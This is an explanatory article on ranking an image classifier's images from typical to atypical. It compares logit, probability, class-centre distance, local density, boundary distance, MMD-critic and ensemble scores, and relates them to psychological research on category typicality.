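# Ranking training images from typical to atypical, and what the order shows about an image classifier

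## What it means for an image to be typical

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and picks a label for it from a fixed list. Engineers make one by training a neural network on photographs that people have already labelled, until the network's labels mostly match the human ones. The trained network may place one photograph of a basketball in the class "basketball" by a wide margin and another only narrowly. Researchers can give each photograph a typicality score, which measures how well it fits its class, then sort the class by score and look at the two ends of the order. Images with high scores are typical and images with low scores are atypical, so which images count as typical depends on the score used.

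Images are easy to rank by typicality, but the rankings are also easy to over-interpret. The top twenty basketball photographs might all include players because the network relies on players to recognise the ball, or because most basketball photographs include players. A different score might also have put twenty pictures of a ball on a bare floor at the top. Telling these cases apart takes some knowledge of how the scores are computed and of what psychologists mean by "typical".

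### From picture to probability

A digital photograph consists of three numbers for each pixel, the amounts of red, green and blue. A neural network passes these numbers through a series of layers, and each layer computes new numbers from the output of the one before. The numbers a layer produces for a picture are called the layer's activations. A layer with 4,096 activations assigns each picture a point in a 4,096-dimensional space, where one can measure the distance between two pictures.

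*Deep Neural Networks Predict Category Typicality Ratings for Images* (Lake, Zaremba and colleagues, 2015) describes a network called OverFeat, which takes a colour picture of 231 by 231 pixels. The first layer slides 96 filters, each 11 pixels square, across the picture and records how strongly each filter responds at each place. Four more layers apply filters to the resulting grids of responses in a similar way, and the last of them produces 1,024 grids. Two further layers combine these into 3,072 activations and then 4,096, from which the final layer computes a raw score for each of 1,000 classes.

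That raw score is the logit. For a class j it is a weighted sum of the activations x:

yⱼ = Σᵢ wᵢⱼ xᵢ

The weight wᵢⱼ is positive if activation i counts towards the class and negative if it counts against. A second formula, the softmax, turns the 1,000 logits into probabilities that add up to one:

zⱼ = exp(yⱼ) / Σₖ exp(yₖ)

Training adjusts the weights in all the layers (145 million numbers in OverFeat) to raise the probability of the correct label across 1.2 million photographs. The labels don't indicate which photographs are good examples of their class. Later classifiers arrange the middle layers differently, but most still end in these two steps.

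Sorting images by logit can give a different order from sorting them by probability. In an invented network with three classes (pillow, sofa and envelope), picture A gets logits of 5, 2 and 1, which gives "pillow" a probability of 0.94. Picture B gets logits of 6, 5.5 and 1. Its pillow logit is higher than A's, but its sofa logit is also high, so its probability of "pillow" is only 0.62. Sorting by logit therefore ranks B as the more typical pillow, while sorting by probability ranks A first.

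### Classes and concepts

The training labels determine the classes. "Zebra" is one of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet, the collection of labelled photographs used to train OverFeat and many later networks, so an ImageNet classifier has a zebra logit for every picture, whether or not it shows a zebra. "Striped" is a concept, which is a property that pictures from different classes can share. Zebras, tigers, deckchairs and some shirts are all striped. The classifier has no "striped" label and therefore no logit for it, even if its activations contain plenty of information about stripes.

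The same photograph can rank high by class and low by concept, or the reverse. A distant zebra in dusty light may score high as a zebra even though its stripes hardly show. A striped sofa scores high for stripes but should score near zero as a zebra. The network has no built-in score for a concept, so a researcher who wants to rank images by one has to construct a score, for instance by finding a direction in the space of activations that represents the concept (a concept activation vector).

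### How people grade the members of a category

Most people agree that a robin and a penguin are both birds, and most also feel that the robin is the better example. Rosch points out in *Principles of Categorization* that English has ways of marking this difference. One can say that a penguin is technically a bird, but it sounds wrong to say that a robin is technically a bird. Psychologists use the word typicality for how good an example something is of its category.

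Rosch and Mervis (1975), in *Family Resemblances*, tested an older view that a category is a list of required features. On this view, anything with all the features belongs, and every member belongs equally, which leaves little room for typicality. They asked 400 students to list the attributes of 120 things, twenty from each of six categories such as furniture, fruit and vehicles. Four of the categories had one attribute that held for all twenty members, and two had none. Members instead had overlapping sets of attributes, like relatives who resemble one another without all sharing a single feature.

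Rosch and Mervis then gave each attribute a weight equal to the number of members that had it, and scored each member by adding up its attributes' weights. For example, one of their later experiments used a category of six made-up "words": JXPHM, XPHMQ, PHMQB, HMQBL, MQBLF and QBLFS. J occurs in one string, X in two, P in three, H in four and M in five, so JXPHM scores 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15. The two middle strings each score 21. Students who learned to tell this kind of category from another made an average of 2.8 errors on each of the middle strings and 5.5 on each of the outermost. After practice they still recognised the middle strings faster, in 560 milliseconds compared with 692 for the outermost.

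For the everyday categories, the order by this sum was close to the order by rated typicality, with rank correlations from 0.84 to 0.94 (1 would mean identical orders). For sets of fifteen pictures each of cars, trucks, airplanes, chairs, tables and lamps, the correlations ranged from 0.69 for lamps to 0.94 for cars.

People also judged a picture of a chair less typical the more attributes it shared with sofas, stools and cushions, and a car less typical the more it shared with trucks, buses and motorcycles. The softmax has a similar effect, since a high logit for a rival class lowers the probability, as it did for picture B. Lake and colleagues draw this parallel but caution that the logits may already reflect some of the effect, because training adjusts them to separate the classes.

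The classic way to collect typicality judgements is a seven-point scale. In *Prototypicality norms for 28 semantic categories*, Uyeda and Mandler (1980) had fifty students rate each word as an example of its category, from 1 (very good) to 7 (very poor). Among birds, robin averaged 2.16, chicken 4.32 and vulture 4.74. Like Rosch, they stressed in their instructions that how good an example something is has nothing to do with how much one likes it. The question needs only slight changes for photographs. Lake and colleagues asked, "How well does this picture fit your idea or image of the category?"

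Typicality can also be measured without a rating scale. According to Vemuri, Shah and Varma (2024), in *How Well Do Deep Learning Models Capture Human Concepts?*, the most common procedure is to give people a category name, such as "bird", and about thirty seconds to write down members of it. The typicality of "robin" is then the share of people who wrote it.

In *THINGSplus*, Stoinski, Perkuhn and Hebart (2023) asked online participants to drag the names of eight members of a category into order, from most to least typical. Participants put words they did not know in a separate box, because people tend to judge things atypical merely for being unfamiliar. When the researchers split their data at random into halves, the two halves agreed almost perfectly (0.97 on average). Agreement with three sets of ratings from other sources was lower (0.72, 0.74 and 0.88). The judgements are therefore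 stable, but depend somewhat on how one asks. Ratings of birds seem less consistent, even though birds are a common example of typicality. Uyeda and Mandler's bird ratings correlated with Rosch's earlier ones at only 0.71, compared with 0.94 for clothing.

What makes these ratings more than a parlour game is how much else they predict. Rosch lists the effects:

- People confirm that a robin is a bird faster than they confirm it of a poor example, and *Categorization Method Affects the Typicality Effect* adds that they also make fewer mistakes.
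- Children learn the good examples of a category before the poor ones.
- Adults who list members of a category tend to start with the typical ones.
- In a sentence about twenty birds twittering on a telephone wire, "sparrow" can replace "bird" without trouble, and "turkey" makes it ridiculous.

Typicality also affects how people name what they see. *The Cognitive Neuroscience of Stable and Flexible Semantic Typicality* describes as classic the finding that people are quickest to call a sparrow a bird but a penguin a penguin. Similarly, THINGS, the picture database that THINGSplus extends, dropped "robin" as a separate entry because people kept labelling it "bird".

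People can be unsure whether the least typical items belong to a category at all. The textbook chapter *Nature of Categories* gives the example of a rug, which a person might count as furniture one day and not the next. An image classifier's training labels don't record this kind of doubt, because each photograph is either in a category's folder or not.

Rosch also warned that speaking of "the prototype" of a category is "a convenient grammatical fiction". The experiments measure degrees of typicality, and they do not show that people store one ideal example of a bird in memory. Similarly, a photograph's position at the top of a classifier's ranking does not show that the network stores anything like that photograph.

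### Typical for whom?

Someone who calls a photograph a typical pillow may mean that people would judge it a good example, that the dataset contains many like it, or that the classifier gives it a high score. These are separate claims. Checking the first requires people's ratings, the second a count of similar images in the dataset, and the third the classifier's output.

Human typicality is different from frequency, though the two are easy to confuse because both suggest something ordinary. Rosch and Mervis report that how typical people found a member of a category depended on how widely its attributes were shared across the category, and did not correlate with how often it occurred. An image's frequency also depends on which of its features are counted. For example, a photograph can show a common kind of pillow from a very rare angle.

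Every training photograph affects the weights, so how often a kind of image appears is related to how well it fits the classifier, but only loosely. A rare kind of image can still score high if it has the features that the network weights heavily, and a common kind can score low if it looks like a neighbouring class.

A photograph of a plain white bed pillow on a made bed can be typical to people but rare in the training data. Lake and colleagues found that people rated rectangular bed pillows as more typical than decorative couch pillows, and noticed that ImageNet's training photographs contain surprisingly few bed pillows. The classifier's score can differ from both measures. In an invented example, people might rank this photograph 2nd for typicality out of a hundred pillow pictures. It might rank 90th by the number of similar training images and 40th by the classifier's logit, because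 the sheets and headboard around the pillow raise the logit. If the photograph were cropped to the pillow, its rank by logit might fall to 80th, while people's ranking would hardly change.

The rank alone isn't enough to explain why the image is 40th. The cause might be the make-up of the dataset, the bedding, or the choice to sort by logit, since sorting by probability would have given a different order.

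### From a ranking to a tested claim

The basic procedure has six steps.

1. Choose a class or a concept, and the images to rank. Training images and new ones are not interchangeable here. Lake and colleagues used new photographs because they worried that the network might score its own training images as typical merely from familiarity.
2. Give every image a score, and write down which score it is.
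3. Sort the images by it.
4. Look at both ends, at enough images that one striking picture does not settle the matter. If bedding shows up in most of the top pillows, check how often it shows up in the class as a whole.
5. Form a hypothesis that could turn out to be false, such as "bedding raises the pillow score".
6. Test it on images that differ in that respect and as little else as possible: the same pillow on a bed, on a sofa and on a bare floor.

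For the last step, researchers used to find suitable photographs or edit them by hand. Image generators have made this quicker. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) describes an AI agent that can generate pictures from a written prompt, such as "a dog standing on the grass", run them through the classifier and read the confidence score for each. If the pillow scores as high on the bare floor as on the bed, the bedding hypothesis is wrong for that pillow, and the researcher returns to the sorted images to look for a better hypothesis.

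## Ranking a class with one trained classifier

A researcher can sort a class's images by at least five numbers from a single trained classifier: the class's logit, its probability, the distance from the image's activations to the class centre, the density of other class members around those activations, and the image's distance to the decision boundary. The same photograph can fall at opposite ends of the order depending on which score is used.

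A toy class of five images shows this. Suppose the network reduces each image to a single activation, its only feature, and the five values are 1, 4, 4.2, 4.4 and 10. Suppose also that the class's logit equals this feature.

### Logit and probability

By logit, the image at 10 is the most typical and the image at 1 the least. The logit has no ceiling, so an image with more of the feature always ranks above one with less. In a real network the logit is a weighted sum of thousands of activations, which also has a geometric form:

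y = Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ = |w| |x| cos θ

Here |w| and |x| are the lengths of the weight and activation vectors, and θ is the angle between them. Lake and colleagues treat the weights as a stored prototype and the logit as a measure of similarity to it. This works well if all the activation vectors are about equally long. If they aren't, length also affects the ranking, because doubling every activation doubles the logit but leaves the angle unchanged. The top of the ranking can then fill up with caricatures, images that show the class's features more strongly than the average member does.

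Probability depends on the rival classes as well, so it can reverse an order by logit, as it did for pillow pictures A and B. Similarly, an image with logits of 8, 7 and 0 has a probability of 0.73 for the first class, while one with 5, 1 and 0 has 0.98. The logarithm of the softmax formula shows why:

ln zⱼ = yⱼ − ln Σₖ exp(yₖ)

Adding 10 to all three logits adds 10 to both terms on the right, and the additions cancel, so only the gaps between logits affect the score. A logit of 8 that is 1 above the next highest gives a lower score than a logit of 5 that is 4 above the next highest.

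Probabilities also bunch up near 1. With only one other class, a lead of 7 gives a probability of 0.9991 and a lead of 14 gives 0.9999992. At a lead of 18, 32-bit arithmetic rounds the probability to exactly 1, so all images with larger leads tie. *Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* (2026) describes this as a loss of information about how difficult an image is. The problem is severe on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. *Distribution Density, Tails, and Outliers in Machine Learning* (Carlini, Erlingsson and Papernot, 2019) reports that most MNIST images get a probability of 0.999 or higher, even mislabelled ones.

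One way around this is to sort by the lead itself, the class's logit minus the highest rival logit. *Know When to Abstain* (2025) includes a margin of this kind among its confidence scores. That paper is about when a classifier should decline to answer, which it must decide without knowing the correct label, so the scores use whichever class comes out on top. Ranking a class's images requires the score for that class. For example, OverFeat classified a red bathtub as a dining table. The probability it gave to dining table may well have been large, but the picture belongs near the bottom of a ranking of bathtubs.

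Entropy has the same limitation. Entropy, −Σₖ zₖ ln zₖ, measures how widely the probability spreads over the classes. *ShiftGuard* (2026) uses it to flag predictions that may be wrong. Probabilities of 0.6, 0.4 and 0 have an entropy of 0.67, while 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 have an entropy of 0.95. Swapping the 0.6 and the 0.4 leaves the entropy at 0.67, even though a different class now has the highest probability.

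### The class centre and the crowd around an image

The class centre μ is the average of the activations of the class's n images, and an image's score is its distance from that point (a smaller distance means more typical):

μ = (1/n) Σᵢ xᵢ  and  d(x) = |x − μ|

In the toy class, the centre is at 23.6/5 = 4.72. The image at 4.4 is closest to it, at a distance of 0.32. The image at 10 is farthest, at 5.28, so the most typical image by logit is the least typical by distance to the centre.

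In plain distance, activations with a wide range outweigh the rest. Suppose one activation has a standard deviation of 10 across the class and another has 0.1. An image that is 5 above average on the first and 0.5 above on the second is extreme only on the second. But the squared differences are 25 and 0.25, so the first adds far more to the distance. Battleday, Peterson and Griffiths (2020), in *Capturing human categorization of natural images*, divide each squared difference by the activation's variance, which changes these values to 0.25 and 25. They try three versions: one variance for everything, one for each activation, and one for each activation in each class.

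Lake and colleagues instead averaged the activations of all 1,300 training images in a class and took the cosine of the angle between that average and a new image's activations. The cosine depends only on the directions of the two vectors, not their lengths, so a caricature doesn't score higher just because its features are strong. *ShiftGuard* averages only images that the classifier labels correctly, which should keep mislabelled images from shifting the average towards another class.

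The centre can also fall where there are hardly any images. In a set of nine pillow photographs, four bed pillows might score close to 1 on some feature, four couch pillows close to 9, and one odd pillow 5. The average would be about 5, so the odd pillow would rank as the most typical even though it resembles neither group.

Local density avoids this by looking at an image's neighbours. Hacohen, Dekel and Weinshall (2022), in *Active Learning on a Budget*, define typicality as the inverse of the average distance to the K nearest neighbours:

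typicality(x) = 1 / [(1/K) Σ |x − xᵢ|], summing over the K nearest images xᵢ

With K = 2, the toy image at 4.2 has neighbours at 4 and 4.4, so its average distance is 0.2, which gives a typicality of 5. The images at 4 and 4.4 each score 3.3, the image at 1 scores 0.32, and the image at 10 scores 0.18. The odd pillow would now come last among the nine.

Hacohen and colleagues compute density without class labels because they use it to decide which images are worth paying someone to label. To rank a class, one would count only neighbours from that class. Otherwise, a photograph of a husky whose nearest neighbours are photographs of wolves could rank as a typical husky. Duplicates also distort the ranking, because two copies of one photograph are at distance zero, and with K = 1 both would get an infinite density score.

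Another weakness is that the highest-scoring images may all come from one dense region. Hacohen and colleagues therefore sort the images into clusters first and take the densest image from each. They tried this on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, using methods that learn from a few labelled images and many unlabelled ones. With only ten labelled images chosen this way, the best of these methods reached 93.2% accuracy, an improvement of 39.4% over random choice. Images from dense regions evidently represent the rest well, at least when labels are this scarce.

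### The smallest change that flips the label

The distance from an image to the decision boundary is the size of the smallest change δ that makes the classifier switch labels:

d(x) = min |δ| such that x + δ gets a different label from x

An image that keeps its label through large changes counts as typical. An image that the classifier already mislabels is on the wrong side of the boundary, and one can give it a distance of zero.

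In the space of the last layer's activations, an image's distance from the boundary between classes a and b, where their logits are equal, is exactly (yₐ − y_b) / |wₐ − w_b|, where y is a class's logit and w is its list of weights. If |wₐ − w_b| is 1 for every pair of classes, the image with logits of 8, 7 and 0 lies 1 from its nearest boundary, and the image with logits of 5, 1 and 0 lies 4 from its nearest boundary. Distance and probability both rank the second image above the first, while the highest logit ranks the first above the second. *Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* treats the distance as proportional to the highest logit, but that cannot hold in general, since adding 10 to every logit raises the highest one without moving any boundary.

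Distance in pixels is harder to work out, because a small change to the picture can cause a large change in the activations. A rough estimate divides the lead in logits by the rate at which it shrinks as the pixels change. A lead of 12 that shrinks by 6 per unit of change disappears after 2 units, while a lead of 5 that shrinks by 1 per unit disappears after 5. This helps to explain why, as Carlini and colleagues found, networks recognise the handwritten 1s in MNIST with very high confidence, yet small changes can make the networks classify them as other digits.

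No formula gives the smallest pixel change that would alter a deep network's label, so researchers search for it. *ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy* (Stock and Cisse, 2017) uses the gradient, which shows whether raising or lowering each colour value would make the correct label less likely. One step moves every value by a small amount ε in that direction, and the next step starts from the altered picture. The score is the number of steps before the label changes. Images that keep their label after ten steps become prototypes, and images that lose it after one step become criticisms.

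This standard is demanding. In another experiment in the same paper, ten steps with ε = 0.001 cut a network's accuracy from 77.31% to 7.96%, so only about one in ten correctly classified images would have qualified as a prototype. The step count is also coarse, because all the images that keep their label through every step tie. Carlini and colleagues instead rank images by the length of the smallest label-changing δ that their search can find, which is more accurate but 10 to 100 times slower. Either kind of search only shows that a change of a certain size is enough to alter the label, and it may have missed a smaller one.

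### Prototype, exemplar and decision-bound models

Psychologists have three well-known models of how people represent categories, and each corresponds to a way of scoring images. In a prototype model, people compare a new thing with the average member of a category. In an exemplar model, they compare it with all the members they remember. In a decision-bound model, they judge which side of a boundary it falls on and how far it is from that boundary.

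*From Pixels to Human Typicality Judgments* (Inbar and Golan, 2025) applies all three to neural network activations. Its prototype model is a bell-shaped distribution centred on the class average, so the score peaks there. Its exemplar model sums small bell-shaped distributions, one around each member, so the score peaks where members crowd together. Its decision-bound model uses logits, which are higher for extreme images than for central ones.

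Battleday and colleagues express the difference between prototypes and exemplars in two short formulas. Both start from a similarity that falls off exponentially with distance:

s(x, z) = exp(−d(x, z))

The prototype score is s(x, μ), the similarity to the class average. The exemplar score is Σ s(x, z), the sum of the similarities to every known member z. The toy class gives these results, with plain distance for d and each image's similarity to itself left out of the sum:

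| Feature (and logit) | Distance to centre | Average distance to two nearest | Summed similarity to the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.72 | 3.1 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 0.72 | 0.3 | 1.54 |
| 4.2 | 0.52 | 0.2 | 1.68 |
| 4.4 | 0.32 | 0.3 | 1.53 |
| 10 | 5.28 | 5.7 | 0.01 |

The decision-bound order starts with the image at 10, the prototype order with the image at 4.4, and the exemplar order with the image at 4.2. The prototype model ranks the image at 4.4 ahead of the one at 4.2 only because the image at 10 raises the average.

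*The Role of Typicality in Object Classification* (Saleh, Elgammal and Feldman, 2016) distinguishes atypical images from images near the boundary between classes. An image can be unusual in many ways, and only some of them make it resemble a rival class. If the boundary in the toy example is at 0, the image at 1 is atypical because it nearly belongs to another class, while the image at 10 is atypical but far from being confused with one. A logit ranking puts the two at opposite ends. The paper adds that standard training concentrates on the boundary, because images that the network already gets right contribute little to its error.

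The three models also make different predictions about real photographs. Inbar and Golan combined each model with five networks and used each of the fifteen combinations to simulate people's typicality judgements. For each simulated set, only the combination that generated it could predict the judgements as well as their randomness allowed. The decision-bound model was clearly the best at assigning labels, but that alone doesn't make it the best account of typicality. It has some support from human behaviour, since Sofer, Crouzet and Serre (2015) found in *Explaining the Timing of Natural Scene Understanding with a Computational Model* that a photograph's distance to a classifier's boundary predicted how people responded when they categorised natural scenes.

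### Choosing a set of images with MMD-critic

Sorting by a score can put many similar images at the top. If twenty of the basketball photographs come from the same game, they might take the first twenty places. Anyone who wants a handful of images to represent the class has to choose them as a set rather than take the top few.

Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016), in *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize! Criticism for Interpretability*, introduced a method for this called MMD-critic. It picks prototypes first and then adds criticisms, images that the prototypes represent poorly. MMD stands for maximum mean discrepancy, a measure of how far two collections of points differ. The method needs a kernel k(x, z), a similarity that equals 1 for identical images and falls towards 0 with distance, such as exp(−|x − z|²). To choose a set S of m prototypes from n images, it maximises

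J(S) = (2/nm) Σᵢ Σⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) − (1/m²) Σⱼ Σₗ k(xⱼ, xₗ)

where i runs over all the images and j and l run over the prototypes. Jitkrittum (2017), in slides on the paper that share its title, labels the two terms relevancy and redundancy. The relevancy term grows when the prototypes resemble many images in the class, and the redundancy term subtracts for prototypes that resemble one another.

Checking every possible set would take far too long, so the method adds one image at a time, choosing whichever raises J the most. Under certain conditions on the kernel, this greedy procedure achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible value of J.

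In the toy class, the first prototype is the image at 4.2, with J = 0.17. Adding the image at 4 or 4.4 would leave J at 0.17, because the relevancy and redundancy terms would both fall by about 0.02. Adding the image at 1 or 10 would raise J to 0.28. J is higher with the image at 1, but only in the fifth decimal place, so that image becomes the second prototype. Every score in the table ranks it last or second to last.

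The criticisms come from a second formula, the witness function, which compares the density of the class at a point with the density of the prototypes there:

f(x) = (1/n) Σᵢ k(x, xᵢ) − (1/m) Σⱼ k(x, xⱼ)

With prototypes at 4.2 and 1, f is 0.20 for the image at 10 and 0.08 for the images at 4 and 4.4, so the image at 10 becomes the first criticism. The objective also includes the logarithm of the determinant of the criticisms' kernel matrix, which penalises criticisms that are too similar.

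However, a criticism can be an ordinary image. The method selects images where f is far from zero in either direction, and f is strongly negative where the prototypes overstate the density of the class. If 4.2 were the only prototype, f would be −0.40 at 4 and 4.4 and 0.20 at 1 and 10, so the first criticism would be one of the most ordinary images in the class. *Understanding collections of related datasets using dependent MMD coresets* (2020) describes the selection without the absolute value, which would pick the images at 1 and 10.

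The method can also pick images from a group that has no prototype before it picks an isolated image. Suppose a class has 1,300 images and the kernel is so narrow that only close neighbours count. An isolated image far from every prototype has an f of about 1/1,300. Each image in a tight group of 100 with no prototype has an f of about 100/1,300, so the method would pick from the group first.

Kim and colleagues ran the method on ImageNet photographs of dog breeds. The criticisms included a black-and-white picture, dogs in motion and dogs in costumes. Kim and colleagues argue that people over-generalise from typical examples, and that criticisms can correct this by showing the minority of cases that the prototypes leave out.

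They also tested this in a pilot study with four participants, reported in Jitkrittum's slides. Each question showed six groups of animals, such as kinds of fox, and asked which group a new photograph belonged to. Participants got 87.5% right with prototypes and criticisms, 75% with prototypes only, 55% with random images and 56% with all the images. They were fastest with prototypes only, taking 1.04 minutes per question, compared with 1.37 with prototypes and criticisms. Four people are too few for a firm conclusion, as Jitkrittum's closing list of questions suggests.

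### A larger test of the selected images

Stock and Cisse objected that MMD-critic makes only indirect use of what the classifier has learned about the differences between classes. They ran a similar test to see whether their count of steps to the boundary would select better images. In each round, a participant saw six images representing each of six ImageNet classes and had to assign a new photograph to one of the classes, so guessing would succeed one time in six.

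Stock and Cisse compared step counts, MMD-critic and probability as ways to choose prototypes and criticisms. The probability method chose prototypes with a score above 0.9 and criticisms with a score below 0.1. Each method had two versions, one with six prototypes per class and one with three prototypes and three criticisms. A seventh condition showed six random images. After discarding answers that took less than 20 seconds or more than 3 minutes, they had 1,600 left.

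| Selection method | Six prototypes | Three prototypes, three criticisms | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps to the boundary | 55.02% | 57.06% | +2.04 |
| MMD-critic | 53.18% | 50.64% | −2.54 |
| Probability | 52.44% | 49.36% | −3.08 |
| Random images | 49.80% | n/a | n/a |

In Stock and Cisse's results, adding criticisms lowered the success rate for two of the three methods. Averaged over the methods, success was 53.5% with prototypes only and 52.4% with criticisms. Their conclusion that adding criticisms "always helps" is inconsistent with these results.

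The paper's other conclusion, that selection by the boundary works best, fits the order of the averages, but the errors are too large to confirm it. The paper gives a "Std" of 3.22 to 3.26 points for each condition. Individual right-or-wrong answers would have a standard deviation close to 50 points, so these figures must be standard errors, and they are consistent with about 230 answers per average. The difference between two such averages has a standard error of about 4.6 points. The best condition beats random images by 7.26 points, or 1.6 standard errors, with a 95% confidence interval from about −2 to +16 points. The changes due to criticisms are all smaller than one standard error.

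The study therefore does not show whether criticisms help or hurt. Reliably detecting a true difference of 7 points would take about three times as many answers per condition, and more if each participant's answers tend to be alike. This larger study did not find the 12.5-point benefit of criticisms seen in Kim and colleagues' pilot, perhaps because the pilot used closely related animals, where unusual examples could help people see what separates one group from another.

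The task also measures how well people can learn the class from a set of images, which is different from how well the images reveal the classifier's behavior. People can learn fairly well what a banana looks like from random images. Stock and Cisse later used their boundary-based selection to examine the classifier's behavior, looking for racial bias in the class "basketball", and its value for that purpose doesn't depend on the outcome of this experiment.

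### Images the classifier trained on

A classifier can make its own training images look more typical than they are. Training reduces the loss −ln zⱼ, where zⱼ is the probability given to the correct class j. The direct push on that class's logit is proportional to 1 − zⱼ, so it is 0.02 for an image with a probability of 0.98 and 0.95 for an image with a probability of 0.05. Training thus raises the scores of the worst-fitting images the most. A large network can do this by memorising details that no other image shares, such as a watermark. Carlini and colleagues found an apparent case in Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small clothing pictures, where an image labelled "shirt" looked like a dress but still got high confidence.

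Training also changes the activations, so distances to the centre and local densities can be distorted in the same way. Leaving an image out when computing its class centre does not fix this, because the distortion comes from the weights, which the image helped to set. The order doesn't change either, since in a class of n images, each image's distance grows by the same factor, n/(n − 1), when it is left out. In the toy example, leaving out the image at 10 moves the centre to 3.4 and increases that image's distance from 5.28 to 6.6, a factor of 5/4.

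The simplest solution is to rank new photographs, as Lake and colleagues did. If the goal is to rank the training images themselves, for instance to find mislabelled ones, each image needs a score from a model that did not train on it. The usual method is to divide the training set at random into, say, five parts, or folds. One then trains a model on four folds, scores the images in the fifth, and repeats this until every fold has been scored. Each of the five models scores 260 images in a class of 1,300.

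In an invented example, a model trained on a photograph of a pillow from below might give it a probability of 0.97, while a model trained without that photograph might give it 0.20. The 0.97 reflects the model's ability to recall the picture, and the 0.20 measures how well the picture fits what the model learned from other pillows.

Near-duplicate images have to go into the same fold, because a model trained on one frame of a basketball game has in effect trained on the next one too. The five models' logits may also be on different scales, so a logit of 12 could be high for one model and average for another. It is safer to convert each score to its rank among the images of the same class in the same fold before merging the lists.

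Scoring on held-out folds takes five training runs, and the resulting ranking describes five substitute classifiers, each trained on 80% of the data, rather than the original. The original classifier may have memorised the image of the pillow from below and classify it correctly. Comparing the original classifier's scores on its training images with its scores on new images of the same class gives an idea of how much memorisation matters. If the two sets of scores are similar, memorisation has probably had little effect on the ranking as a whole, though individual images may still be out of place.

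## Ranking a class with several trained models

A classifier's weights start at random values, and the training program shuffles the photographs before each pass. Two networks with the same design and training photographs therefore end up with different weights, and they can rank the members of a class differently even if they are equally accurate. A photograph may be near the bottom of one network's ranking because of what it shows, or because of chance in that training run.

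Training several models helps to separate the two explanations, but it also slightly changes what the ranking describes. One model's ranking describes that model, including any accidents of its training, so it suits someone checking a classifier already in use. A ranking averaged over many models is more informative about the photographs and the training method.

### How much of a ranking is chance

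Li and Ni (2026), in *Measured or Real?*, trained the same network eight times on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and eight times on CIFAR-10. In each run they gave all 50,000 training images two scores. EL2N, measured early in training, is the length of the difference between the network's probabilities and the correct answer (1 for the right class and 0 for the others). Dynamic uncertainty is how much the probability the network assigns to the right class fluctuates from one pass through the data to the next. A high score on either measure marks an image as difficult.

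They then estimated each score's reliability, the share of its variance across images that would reappear in a new run. For EL2N this was 0.58 on CIFAR-100 and 0.55 on CIFAR-10, so 42% to 45% of the variance in a single run's scores was due to chance. Dynamic uncertainty was more reliable, at 0.84 and 0.79, probably because it uses many passes instead of one.

Averaging over runs reduces the noise. If one run has reliability ρ₁, the average of K runs has reliability

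ρ_K = Kρ₁ / (1 + (K − 1)ρ₁)

To reach 0.9 on CIFAR-100, EL2N needs seven runs and dynamic uncertainty needs two.

Rankings within a single class may be less reliable than these figures suggest. With two runs per score, some of Li and Ni's reliability estimates for individual CIFAR-100 classes were close to zero or slightly negative. However, their within-class measure also treats a whole class scoring higher in one run than in the other as disagreement, even though such a shift doesn't change the order of the images.

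Kwok, Anand and colleagues (2024) trained a network 40 times on CIFAR-10 for *Dataset Difficulty and the Role of Inductive Bias*, the most thorough study of how retraining affects ranks. They averaged each score over five runs, did the same with another five, and compared the two orders. Depending on the score, the median image moved 1,500 to 5,000 places out of 50,000 (3% to 10%), and 5% to 20% of the images moved from one half of the order to the other. Difficult images generally had more variable scores than easy ones, so the exact score of an atypical image is especially uncertain. Easy images can also change rank, because their scores are so close together that a small change moves an image past many others.

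Memorised details seem to vary a lot between training runs. In *Memorization in image classification*, Attri and Guth (2026) trained networks on images with random labels, which a network can only learn by memorising each image. Networks that started from different weights made different predictions on new images, whereas networks trained on real labels mostly agree.

### Five ways to score an image

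Carlini and colleagues wanted scores that reflect the data rather than one model. They chose five and computed them for MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They did not define "well represented" in advance, because they expected to learn from cases where plausible definitions conflict.

Their first score is the distance in pixels to the decision boundary.

The second, holdout retraining, measures how much a model's output for an image changes after further training without that image. It takes four steps:

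1. Train a model on a set of images that includes the one to be scored.
2. Record the probabilities the model gives for that image.
3. Continue training on a separate set of images, with smaller adjustments to the weights, until the loss stops falling.
4. Compare the new probabilities with the old ones.

Carlini and colleagues compared the old probabilities pₖ with the new probabilities qₖ using the symmetric KL divergence, Σₖ (pₖ − qₖ) ln(pₖ/qₖ). In a classifier with two classes, a photograph scores 0.08 if its probability of "pillow" falls from 0.9 to 0.8, and 1.83 if it falls from 0.9 to 0.3. A photograph with a small change counts as typical, since other pillow photographs evidently support the same answer.

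The second stage needs to start from the already trained weights. When Carlini and colleagues trained the second model from scratch, chance differences between the two runs made the rankings unstable. The drawback is that the second model has already been trained on the image being scored, so the score measures how quickly the model loses what it learned from that image as it trains on others.

The third and fourth scores both use an ensemble, a group of models trained for the same task. Agreement compares the models' probabilities in pairs, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

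JS(p, q) = ½ Σₖ pₖ ln(pₖ/mₖ) + ½ Σₖ qₖ ln(qₖ/mₖ), where m is the average of p and q

The score is the average over all pairs of models, and a low value means the models agree. A simpler measure, confidence, is each model's highest probability for any class, averaged over the models.

Confidence and agreement can rank photographs differently. Suppose three models have to choose between "pillow" and "sofa". For photograph A, two models give "pillow" a probability of 0.9, and the third gives it 0.1 and "sofa" 0.9. For photograph B, all three give "pillow" 0.5. Average confidence is 0.9 for A and 0.5 for B, while divergence is 0.16 for A and zero for B. A therefore ranks as more typical than B by confidence but less typical by agreement, because models that all assign the same probabilities agree perfectly, even when those probabilities are 0.5.

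The meaning of agreement between models also depends on how the models differ. The paper's main text describes models of various sizes trained on different subsets of the data. The appendix instead describes networks of one design with different starting weights and, for ImageNet, eleven ready-made networks of different designs. If every model trained on an image, all of them may have memorised it, and their agreement is then weak evidence of how well other images support it.

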